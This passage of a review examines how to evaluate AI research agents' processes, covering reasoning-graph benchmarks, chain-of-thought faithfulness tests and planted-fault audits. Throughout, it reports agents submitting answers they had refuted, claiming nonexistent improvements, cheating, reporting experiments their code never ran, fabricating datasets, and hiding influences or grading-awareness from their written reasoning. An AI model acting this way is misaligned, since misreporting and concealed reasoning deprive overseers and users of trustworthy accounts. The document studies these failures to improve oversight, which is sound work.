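For example, an agent proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester, but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are only approximate. In the graph, a judgement contradicts a hypothesis and no link leads from that hypothesis to a new one, a pattern called "contradiction without repair".

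The table gives the most important patterns and how many records contained each.

| Pattern | What the graph contains | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Belief never revised | No link from any hypothesis to a replacement | 71% |
| Ignored evidence | A result that the agent collected but never used | 68% |
| Evidence-led hypothesis | A hypothesis formed after, and from, a result | 65% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no link to a test | 53% |
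| Revision after refutation | A contrary result followed by a new hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that such agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically, and that their process cannot justify their results. The ester example and others in the paper support this, but the percentages are harder to interpret.

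### What the percentages mean

A record counts towards the 68% if it contains even one ignored result. If an agent ignores each result independently with probability *p*, the chance that a record with *n* results contains at least one ignored result is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 22, this is 68%. An agent that makes good use of 95% of its results could therefore produce the headline figure. With ten results per record, the same agent would score 40%, so running more tests also worsens an agent's score.

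This may explain an odd feature of the results by model:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the most tasks and also ignored evidence most often. It made more tool calls than the other models, so it had more results to ignore. GPT-OSS-120B appears more careful, but 41% of its records contained malformed responses. The text of the same appendix is inconsistent with its table. The text gives the rate of ignored evidence as 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and the rate of revision after refutation as 4% and 1%, respectively. The table is consistent with the figures in the main paper, so it is probably correct.

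The figures for revision don't measure how often agents revise their beliefs when they should. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, but its record still counts among the 71% in which beliefs never changed. Likewise, the 26% is a share of all records, including those in which no result contradicted a hypothesis.

The annotation rules also make a finding of ignored evidence more likely. The annotating model had to label every tool output as evidence, presumably including routine messages confirming that a file was saved. That may be why the rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in domains where the agent only has to follow a procedure, and lowest, at 60%, where it has to test hypotheses. The model also had to leave out any link it was unsure of. This is cautious when a link counts in the agent's favour, but "ignored evidence" and "untested claim" are identified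 by missing links, so each link the model misses can be counted as a fault. Links between distant messages are probably the easiest to miss, because the model works through the record in windows.

One of the paper's examples is debatable for this reason. An agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, and the researchers say it never used the list. But in the excerpt they print, the agent refers to the list twice and decides to focus on the methyl esters in it before trying compounds one at a time. A reader might call this poor use of evidence rather than no use, a difference the graph can't represent.

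### What the agreement check establishes

To validate the annotations, three experts reviewed 25 records. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of the items, with a PABAK (the adjusted kappa described earlier) of 0.853, and with the model on 95.7%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the automatic annotation is about as good as expert judgement.

Cohen's kappa for the same data is 0.067, which is close to chance. The researchers attribute this to nearly all the items falling in one category, "correct", and kappa does behave badly in that situation. But the category also shows that the experts were checking labels the model had already made. Agreement therefore means only that they accepted the model's label, and a reviewer who accepted every label would agree with the model 100% of the time.

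The published figures allow a closer look. One expert accepted 92.8% of the labelled steps and another accepted 99.3%. If the two had scattered their objections at random, they would have agreed on

0.928 × 0.993 + 0.072 × 0.007 = 92.2%

of the steps. They actually agreed on 92.1%. So the experts rarely objected to a label, but these two showed no sign of objecting to the same ones. We can conclude that most labels look acceptable to an expert who reads them. We can't conclude that experts working alone would have produced the same graph, or that they would have noticed the missing links on which the worst patterns depend.

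Independent labelling can work when the categories are concrete. For *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), two researchers separately labelled 11 records of agents trying to discover a hidden equation, and agreed with a kappa of 0.94. They then divided up the rest and labelled 10,926 steps by hand. Their categories included whether the agent had repeated its previous hypothesis or only changed a number in the equation, which a labeller can see by comparing two lines. Agreeing on whether a result "informs" a judgement is much harder.

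### Do good patterns lead to good results?

Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether the patterns affect success. The obvious test is to compare how often records with and without a pattern succeed on tasks of the same difficulty. Corral has the data for this, since every task has an answer. Ríos-García and colleagues build a detailed statistical model of success, but its predictors are the task, the agent's design and how well each underlying model answered a separate set of questions on knowledge and reasoning, not the graph patterns.

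The most successful of the three models revised its beliefs after refutation most often, as one would hope, but it also ignored the most evidence. Three models are too few for either result to mean much.

Another of their experiments comes closer. It replayed part of an earlier run and let the agent continue from there. In ion identification and spectroscopy, replaying the first one or two steps of a successful run helped little or not at all, while replaying nearly the whole run helped a great deal. Replaying nearly the whole of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less. So an agent's earlier work strongly affects whether it succeeds. But the replayed steps contained facts and mistakes as well as habits of reasoning, and a late step in a successful run may nearly give away the answer. Testing the effect of a pattern would require changing only that pattern, for instance by adding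 the test that the agent omitted.

The patterns still have some value, because submitting an answer one has just refuted is bad practice whether or not it predicts failure on these tasks. But to judge conclusions that nobody can check, an evaluator needs to know how the patterns relate to success, and Corral doesn't yet provide that information.

### Counting missed opportunities

Shi and colleagues also build a graph, but they count differently. For each criterion, a program finds the situations that call for a certain response and calculates

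score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

For instance, when an agent runs an experiment, it should examine the result and say what it means. When the evidence contradicts one of its ideas, it should either fix the idea or give a cause for the failure. If no idea is ever contradicted, the agent gets no score for revision, rather than a zero. A criterion with fewer than five opportunities also stays out of the average. These rules avoid both counting problems in Corral. A long record doesn't look worse just for being long, and an agent that was right from the start isn't penalized.

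In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the status of one of the agent's claims, and 30 of 62 experiments ended with a result that the agent read, judged and didn't later withdraw. The run's experimentation score is the mean of these two shares, 0.52. The agent also dealt properly with all three of its contradicted ideas, but three is too few for a score.

The method gives credit only for what the agent did, so a written hypothesis gets none until the agent runs something that tests it. The program also discards any label whose supporting quotation doesn't appear word for word in the record. Corral instead keeps such labels and logs a warning, which it did more than 20,000 times.

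The models here are much newer, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and the 119 runs come from existing benchmarks. Agents were poor judges of their own results. Where the benchmark had logged the actual results, only 16% of the improvements agents claimed in one benchmark and 29% in another were real. In the first benchmark, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that hadn't occurred.

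Shi and colleagues check one of their four criteria, the absence of cheating, against outside evidence. One of the benchmarks had published its auditors' rulings on 90 runs, and the program flagged 10 of the 11 that the auditors had found to be cheating. It also flagged at least a dozen that they had cleared, though some of these may be real cheating, since the program looks for more kinds than the auditors did. The other three criteria, on evidence, experiments and revision, have no such check. Scores were stable, with a median change of 0.04 when the same model rescored a record and 0.08 when a different model did, but this is evidence only of reliability.

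The experimentation score is flawed because the program can't distinguish an agent that drew no conclusion from one that didn't write its conclusion down. Claude Opus 5 gets 0.08 and GPT-5.5 gets 0.51, mainly because Claude Opus 5's records leave out most of its reasoning. None of the four criteria includes the study's best predictor of success, the number of new ideas tried in the second half of a run.

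A program can avoid these judgements about meaning if the task provides feedback. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluates agents that repeatedly modify a solution and receive a score after each attempt. It uses those scores, rather than a model's opinion, to calculate how well the agents choose a direction, carry it out and respond to feedback. This is reproducible, but it requires a trusted score at every checkpoint, which is a form of ground truth.

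### Comparing the research with the report

The methods so far examine only the research, while *MiroEval* also compares it with the agent's report. The benchmark tests 13 commercial or openly available systems on 100 tasks based on the kinds of request real users make, and 70 of the tasks are text-only. A model first condenses each record into a list of steps and main findings. GPT-5.2 then gives two groups of scores.

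Five scores describe the research: breadth of search, depth of analysis, whether the agent refines its conclusions as evidence comes in, how critically it treats its sources, and efficiency. Three more describe what *MiroEval* calls alignment: whether the main findings reached the report, whether the report's conclusions can be traced back to the research, and whether the agent dealt with conflicts between its sources. The process score is

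*S* = α × *S*(research) + (1 − α) × *S*(alignment),

where each *S* on the right is the average for its group. The published numbers fit α = 0.5.

The most useful result is that all 13 systems score higher for getting their findings into the report than for reaching conclusions that can be traced to the research. MiroThinker-H1, the top system, scores 87.0 on the first measure and 63.3 on the second, and Doubao scores 65.7 and 36.8. The reports therefore contain a good deal that the recorded research doesn't account for. This extra material may be invention, knowledge the model already had, or the product of steps missing from the record. Only invention is clearly a fault in the research, and a system that shows an incomplete record will lose points however well it worked.

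A case study shows how the comparison can catch unsupported conclusions. The task was to rank the companies that hire the most graduates from China's leading universities, but public data were too patchy to support a ranking. MiroThinker-H1 decided early which kinds of employer to count and ended up listing candidates without ranking them. Two related systems, one of which had collected more evidence, reported conclusions that went beyond what they had found. A grader who saw only the reports might well have preferred a confident ranking.

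### Does the MiroEval score measure the process?

The main evidence of validity is a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and the quality of the reports, calculated across whole systems, of which there are only 13. More capable systems probably do better research and write better reports, so the two scores would correlate even if the quality of the research on a given task had no effect on the report. The correlation also depends heavily on the four strongest systems. For the other nine, the published text-only scores give a correlation of only about 0.6. OpenAI's models graded both the process and the reports, so the same biases may have affected both scores.

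Five people also ranked ten systems on five of the tasks. Their ranking was close to the benchmark's (Kendall's tau of 0.91, where 1 means identical order), and the top three were the same. But they saw the research and the report together and ranked only overall quality, so the result supports the benchmark's overall score but provides little evidence about the process score. To test the process score, one could show people the same report with two different research histories and see whether they and the grader prefer the same one.

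Replacing the GPT graders with Gemini models raised the process scores of six systems by 17 to 21 points but did not change their overall ranking. A process score of 73 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same grader. MiroMind, the company that built the benchmark, also makes the system that ranked first.

### Running the experiment again

A grader can run the code as well as read the record. *MechEvalAgent* does this for research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The field suits this kind of grading because researchers can test many of their claims by changing part of the network and observing the effect.

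Agents must submit a plan, the code, an explanation of the code and a report. An automatic grader then makes three checks. For coherence, it compares the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another. For reproducibility, the same model starts a new session and tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report. For generalisation, the grader writes questions that anyone who understood the finding should be able to answer.

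The researchers tried it on a replication of a known result, an open question about how language models represent sarcasm, and a project by human researchers. In some cases, an agent claimed to have removed parts of the network to test their effect, but its code did not do this. Someone who read only the report could not have noticed the discrepancy.

Rerunning an experiment gives strong evidence that the numbers are real, but weaker evidence that the experiment was a good one. This is particularly true if the same model reruns it, because a model that misunderstands a method may misunderstand it again. *MechEvalAgent* reports three case studies but no detection or false-alarm rates. It acknowledges that the questions about generalisation often miss the point, and it lists how to evaluate the evaluators as an open problem.

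### Adding the criteria together

*MiroEval* combines two groups of criteria into one score and gives each group equal weight (α = 0.5). Because five criteria assess the research and three assess alignment, each research criterion gets 10% of the weight and each alignment criterion about 17%. A system can therefore make up for losing six points on traceability by gaining ten on efficiency. It is hard to see why saving a few searches should compensate for conclusions that can't be traced to the research.

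The published scores for the text-only tasks show how much the choice of weights matters. The table ranks five of the 13 systems by research scores alone, by the benchmark's equal weighting, and by alignment scores alone.

| | Research score | Alignment score | Rank, research only | Rank, equal weights | Rank, alignment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 72.0 | 74.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
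| MiroThinker-H1 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 70.2 | 52.1 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 60.8 | 67.6 | 11 | 9 (tied) | 6 |

Qwen-3.5-Plus ranks third or last depending on the weights, and would be seventh at α = 0.75. Manus-1.6-Max beats it when α is below about 0.62, but not above that. The top systems are much less sensitive to the weights because they do well on both groups, although OpenAI Deep Research would overtake MiroThinker-H1 if α exceeded 0.75. A single score is therefore fairly safe for systems that are good at everything, but misleading for systems with uneven abilities, for which the evaluation would be most informative.

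Medicine had the same problem decades ago. Reviewers who combine the results of clinical trials want to give less weight to badly conducted ones, and they had devised many scales that award points for features such as random assignment and blinding. *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni et al., JAMA, 1999) applied 25 of these scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. On six scales, the trials rated high-quality showed no advantage for the newer form, while those rated low-quality showed one. On seven scales, the reverse was true. On the remaining twelve, the quality rating made little difference to the result. A reviewer who trusted only the trials rated high-quality could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the scale.

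The total scores were not significantly associated with the trials' results, but one individual criterion was. When the people assessing the outcome knew which drug each patient had received, trials exaggerated the benefit of the newer form by 35% on average. The total scores concealed this effect because they combined that criterion with many others. Jüni and colleagues recommended that reviewers examine the important criteria individually.

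Their study could show this because each trial had a result to compare with the quality scores. Corral and the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used also have results, so researchers could use the same method to test which process criteria correlate with success and which only add noise. They could also estimate weights for the criteria from the same data, though those weights might not hold for other kinds of research.

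Scores don't have to be added. Lee and colleagues required work to pass every question, so good work in one place can't offset a false claim in another, but this rule makes the overall grade less stable. Shi and colleagues don't combine their four criteria, so the user has to decide how much a fabricated result matters compared with a wasted experiment. Combining the criteria would build that decision into a formula that most readers of the final score will never see.

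## Does the written reasoning show how the work was really produced?

Most of these scoring methods treat an agent's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its result. An example in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an account can mislead. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and wrote that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

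A perfect grader of the written reasoning would find nothing wrong here, because the show is popular and popularity is a sensible reason to choose it. But that reason had little to do with the choice. An agent could similarly take the first statistical method it saw and then write a good defence of it.

It helps to separate three properties of written reasoning. Suppose an agent leaves three readings out of an analysis and explains that the thermometer was faulty.

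| Property | Question | How the explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** (in the logician's sense) | Do the steps follow? | The fault affected other readings, not these three |
| **Faithful** | Did the stated steps matter? | The agent would have dropped the readings anyway, because they spoiled the fit |
| **Complete** | Is anything decisive missing? | The fault mattered, but the agent looked for one only because the readings spoiled the fit |

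A grader can often judge validity from the text alone. The other two properties are facts about the agent, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that there are no ground-truth explanations to compare the agent's account with. Researchers therefore change what the agent reads and see what happens to its answers.

### Stated reasons and logged actions

Logs avoid part of this problem. If the software that runs an agent stores every command and its output, the log stays the same whatever the agent writes about it. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying an agent's tool calls to check whether its claims match what it did.

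Only records kept by something other than the agent have this advantage. The output of the completion checker, which reported 41 of 41 runs, is also in the record, but the agent wrote the checker, so its output is closer to a statement by the agent than to an independent observation.

Logs also don't record reasons. In the thermometer example, a log might show that the agent plotted the fit before it checked the thermometer. That order is suspicious, but a careful scientist might follow it too.

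### Planting a hint

The most common test of written reasoning (or "chain of thought", as machine-learning papers call it) plants a possible influence and looks for it in the text. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and its reasoning should say so. The score is

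acknowledgement rate = (switches whose reasoning admits using the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Turpin's team arranged the examples in a prompt so that the answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. Both changes swayed the models, but their explanations mentioned neither.

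Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. Young reports that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence of disclosure. The 25% covers only answers that a hint had changed. If hints change 20 answers in 100, a model with this rate leaves out the hint in 15 of the 100, and the test doesn't cover the other 80.

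Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 attempts. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. By a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. An evaluator who stores only the answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

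The test doesn't need an answer key, since it doesn't matter whether B is correct. But it does rely on another kind of ground truth, because the experimenter inserted the hint and knows what to look for. Someone reading the record of a real research project doesn't know in advance which influences to look for.

Even with that knowledge, the rates are uncertain. Models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses, so some switches would have happened without the hint. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between classifiers fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

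Mentioning hints more often doesn't always make a model's written reasoning a fuller account of how it produced its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a way of adjusting a model's internal activity so that it mentions hints more often. The adjustment may simply increase the model's focus on the hint, in which case the written reasoning mentions the hint more but reveals no more about what else influenced the answer.

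### When the influence comes through a tool

Research agents get much of their information from files, searches and programs rather than from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters. They asked 15 recent open models about contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

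Mentioning the user's views wasn't enough to count as open. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to them. If *f* is the share of answers that match the user's views and *v* the share of those whose reasoning states this decision, then

unrecorded adoption = *f* × (1 − *v*).

For example, if *f* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.6, 20% of all answers match the user's views without any recorded decision to do so.

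All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views. Instructing the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer narrowed the gap in unrecorded adoption for only seven models, and for four of those mainly because they disclosed less about the user's message.

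The results probably exaggerate how much the models concealed. Each question has two sides, so a model that ignored the user's views would still match them about half the time, and the overall matching rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Still, some of the "unrecorded adoption" may be coincidence, especially with tools, if models pay less attention to tool output.

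### Editing the reasoning

Hints test for things missing from the text. To find out whether the text itself matters, researchers can change it. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, using several kinds of edit:

- **Cutting.** The model has to answer after reading only the first part of its reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the rest.
- **Corrupting.** The researchers insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer ignores the mistake, it may not depend on that step.
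- **Paraphrasing.** The researchers reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The answer should stay the same if the meaning is what matters.

Young's main finding is that the same model relied on its written reasoning much more for some kinds of question than for others. Faithfulness measured on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness on another.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though. A model that notices and corrects the planted mistake, as a good reasoner should, will also reach its original answer. As models get better at catching errors, the corruption test may make them look less faithful.

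### A score for silent failures

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a score that combines such edits with other checks. A silent failure is a right answer with faulty reasoning, like the cancelling sign errors earlier. In the paper's example, a model calculates the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It writes 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to get the correct answer of $15.

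The score has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- *P*, step validity, which comes from a step checker
- *S*, support, which combines a verifier's opinion on whether the answer follows from the reasoning with the effect of editing important steps
- *C*, consensus, or how far 16 fresh solutions agree on the answer
- *D*, stability, or how similar the reasoning is among the solutions that give the most common answer

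To make each edit, a program changes one claim in one step, leaves everything else alone and records which way the answer should move. A model then reads the edited reasoning and answers. If the subtraction in the example becomes 55 − 40 = 15 and the adjustment is unchanged, the answer should rise to $20. If the answer stays at $15, it doesn't depend on the written steps.

The parts combine as a weighted geometric mean,

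score = 100 × *P*^*w*₁ × *S*^*w*₂ × *C*^*w*₃ × *D*^*w*₄,

where the weights add up to 1. If any part is zero, so is the score, whereas an average would let the other three make up for it. The protection is weaker when a part is merely low. With equal weights, a solution that gets 0.1 for step validity and 0.9 for everything else scores 52, compared with 70 for a simple average.

Nobody has yet shown that the score works. Shukla and colleagues plan to test it on 2,400 solutions to school and competition problems, which human experts would label, but they report no results. The weights and thresholds would also come from expert labels, so setting up the score requires ground truth, even though using it doesn't require reference answers. The method gives no score if fewer than two edits pass its quality checks. They calculate that with three attempted edits, each with an assumed 55% chance of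 passing, this would happen 43% of the time.

A more basic problem with calling this faithfulness is that, to keep the checks independent, the model that reads the edited reasoning must come from a different family than the one that wrote it. The edits therefore show whether the text would lead another model to the answer, not whether it led the original model there. The paper claims only that the visible reasoning agrees with the answer. Checking this is still useful for catching bad derivations, but it wouldn't have exposed the real reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*.

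### Predicting answers to altered questions

If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, it should help someone predict what the model will do when the facts change. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a test of this. A model answers a question and gives its reasoning. A second model, the simulator, sees an altered version of the question and predicts the first model's answer, once with the reasoning and once without. The first model then answers the altered question, and both predictions are checked against its answer.

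Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the simulators' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37% on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Results were similar when the simulators read the models' written reasoning instead of explanations meant for users.

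However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five simulators. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result on more varied behaviour. Their automated investigator looks for surprising responses to realistic prompts, mostly from real user conversations, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, one model misread a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Explanations from two models didn't help any of five simulators predict the effect of such edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the results differ because Mayne and colleagues used simpler tasks, which asked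 for classifications from a few listed facts. Research is more like the varied tasks, because many things could influence each decision.

There is also evidence that success with planted hints doesn't carry over to other influences. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps the simulator, which raised the simulator's score by 35 points with planted hints but its accuracy by only 2 points with general changes to the question. A model could therefore learn to report the kinds of hints researchers plant while its other reasons remain almost as hard to identify as before.

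An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without having produced it, because the explanation may only describe a pattern in that behaviour. A colleague who has watched someone for years may predict their choices better than they can explain them.

Looking inside the model might give more direct evidence. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words as it writes and train a classifier to spot unfaithful reasoning from those words. But Karvonen and colleagues tried three other tools that read internal activity, and none improved predictions of how edits would change behaviour. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them.

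### Does difficult reasoning have to be written down?

Hint tests may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can take in a hint such as "the answer is B" as it reads the question, with hardly any reasoning. A long calculation requires more. Nwadike and colleagues draw on mathematical work by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer performs a fixed number of operations in sequence for each word or word fragment it writes. This is not expected to be enough for problems whose steps depend on one another and increase in number as the problem grows. A model that writes down intermediate results can read them back and continue. In an idealised setting, *t* written steps are enough to reproduce *t* steps of any computation.

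If this is right, a model must write out some of its working when a problem is hard enough. But the theory doesn't say how hard the problem must be for a particular model, and a large model may do a good deal of work before it writes anything. The text also only has to be useful to the model, and may not be useful to a human reader. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

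*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the related argument that hint tests confuse faithfulness with completeness. A hint can change the answer by changing the written steps, even if the model never mentions the hint. The steps then do affect the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn that the hint shaped them. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a cause of the answer, but it is less reassuring to an evaluator, who wants to know about the hint.

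The direct evidence is mixed. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later actions well, but Mythos 5 sometimes reasons about how its work will be graded without writing this down. Gema and colleagues found that both GPT-OSS models left fewer influences out of their written reasoning when set to reason longer, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear improvement.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) which suggests that whether a model will use a hint is sometimes settled very early. Simple classifiers predicted hint use from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and they did as well as another model that read the entire reasoning afterwards. This result also concerns hints, so it doesn't contradict the claim about long calculations.

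In research, that claim probably applies best to derivations and difficult debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last. It gives much less assurance about decisions such as which of two analyses to report, because a model may be able to make them without writing anything down.

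## Does the working record reveal faults that the finished work hides?

If an agent runs two analyses and reports only one, a reader of the finished paper sees only that one, but the agent's logs contain both, even if it never wrote down why it chose between them as it did. To measure how much the logs help a grader, researchers need projects with known faults, and the simplest way to get such projects is to add the faults deliberately.

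### Planting a fault

Researchers insert an error into an existing piece of work and ask a grader to find it. Because they know what they changed, they have ground truth about that one detail, even if they don't know whether the work's conclusions are true. Grading both altered and unaltered copies gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Running the grader once with the paper alone and once with the working record as well shows what the record adds.

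Suppose an agent trained an image classifier on 1,000 pictures, tested it on 200 others, and described the test in a paper. A researcher then edits the code so that the 200 test pictures also go into the training set, and changes the logs to match, but leaves the paper as it was. The paper still describes a fair test, and only the code and logs show that the classifier was trained on the test pictures.

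Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, planted faults of this kind in work by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two openly available systems that take a machine-learning project from hypothesis to finished paper. They studied four faults:

- **Poor benchmark choice.** The system tests its method on easy datasets and ignores harder or more representative ones.
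- **Data leakage.** Information from the test data gets into training, as in the example above.
- **Metric misuse.** The system reports whichever measure of success flatters the result.
- **Selection after the fact.** The system tries many variants and reports the one that did best on the test data.

The researchers first tested whether the two systems commit these faults unprompted. They invented a task unlikely to be in any model's training data, in which the systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule (for example, exactly three triangles and an even number of squares). Because they controlled the task, they could include conditions that would expose each fault.

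In a test of benchmark choice, two AI research systems had to pick four datasets from a randomly ordered list of 20 of known difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list more than 80% of the time, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but favoured the easy datasets when the list also gave the best known score on each one.

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which should limit a method that hasn't seen those labels to about 80% or 70% accuracy. Several reported scores exceeded this limit, and a few reached 100%. The systems had replaced the test data with a smaller sample or with data they made up, rather than training on it, and their papers often didn't mention the replacement. Luo and colleagues added this to their list as a fifth fault, dataset fabrication.

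### Reversing the test scores

The trap for selection after the fact depends on how machine-learning researchers divide their data. They train on one part, compare variants on a second (the validation data), and use the third (the test data) only once, at the end. If they instead choose between variants by test score, they may pick one that scored well by luck. For example, if ten variants are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best score will on average be about three points too high. Readers can't detect this from a paper that reports only the winner.

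Both systems use a language model to choose their most promising experiment. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each. In the normal condition, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A model that ignored the test scores would make the same choices in both conditions.

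| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the worst candidate to picking it about half the time. The reason is that both systems show the judge the test scores.

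This experiment is strong because it changes one thing and needs no answer key, but it is evidence about the systems rather than about any particular paper. In an ordinary project, the same candidate may score best on all three parts of the data, so the bad selection rule would do no harm.

### What the record adds

The audit in the first version of the study (2025) used 200 cases for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. Poor benchmark choice and selection after the fact had occurred naturally. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so the researchers planted them by hand. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. It looked for one named fault at a time, following written rules on what to check.

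| | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| **Overall** | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

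With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance, flagging 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the sound ones. Adding the logs and code helped with every type of fault. For selection after the fact, it raised the detection rate from 32% to 67% and left the false-alarm rate almost unchanged.

The version published in October 2026 includes dataset fabrication among the faults and reports higher accuracy, 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the record. It also reports an F1 score of 0.81 with the record. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with the detection rate. When half the cases are faulty, accuracy and F1 together determine both error rates. If the two figures describe all the cases pooled, the detection rate was about 79% and the false-alarm rate about 16%. The auditor would then have found about as many faults as in 2025, with roughly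 half as many false alarms.

### How many alarms are real

Having half the projects faulty is convenient for measurement but tells us little about what a flag would mean in use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects have the fault. At the 2025 rates, the auditor flags 78 of those 100, and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Of its 348 flags, only about 22% are real. In general, if *p* is the share of projects that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

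share of flags that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

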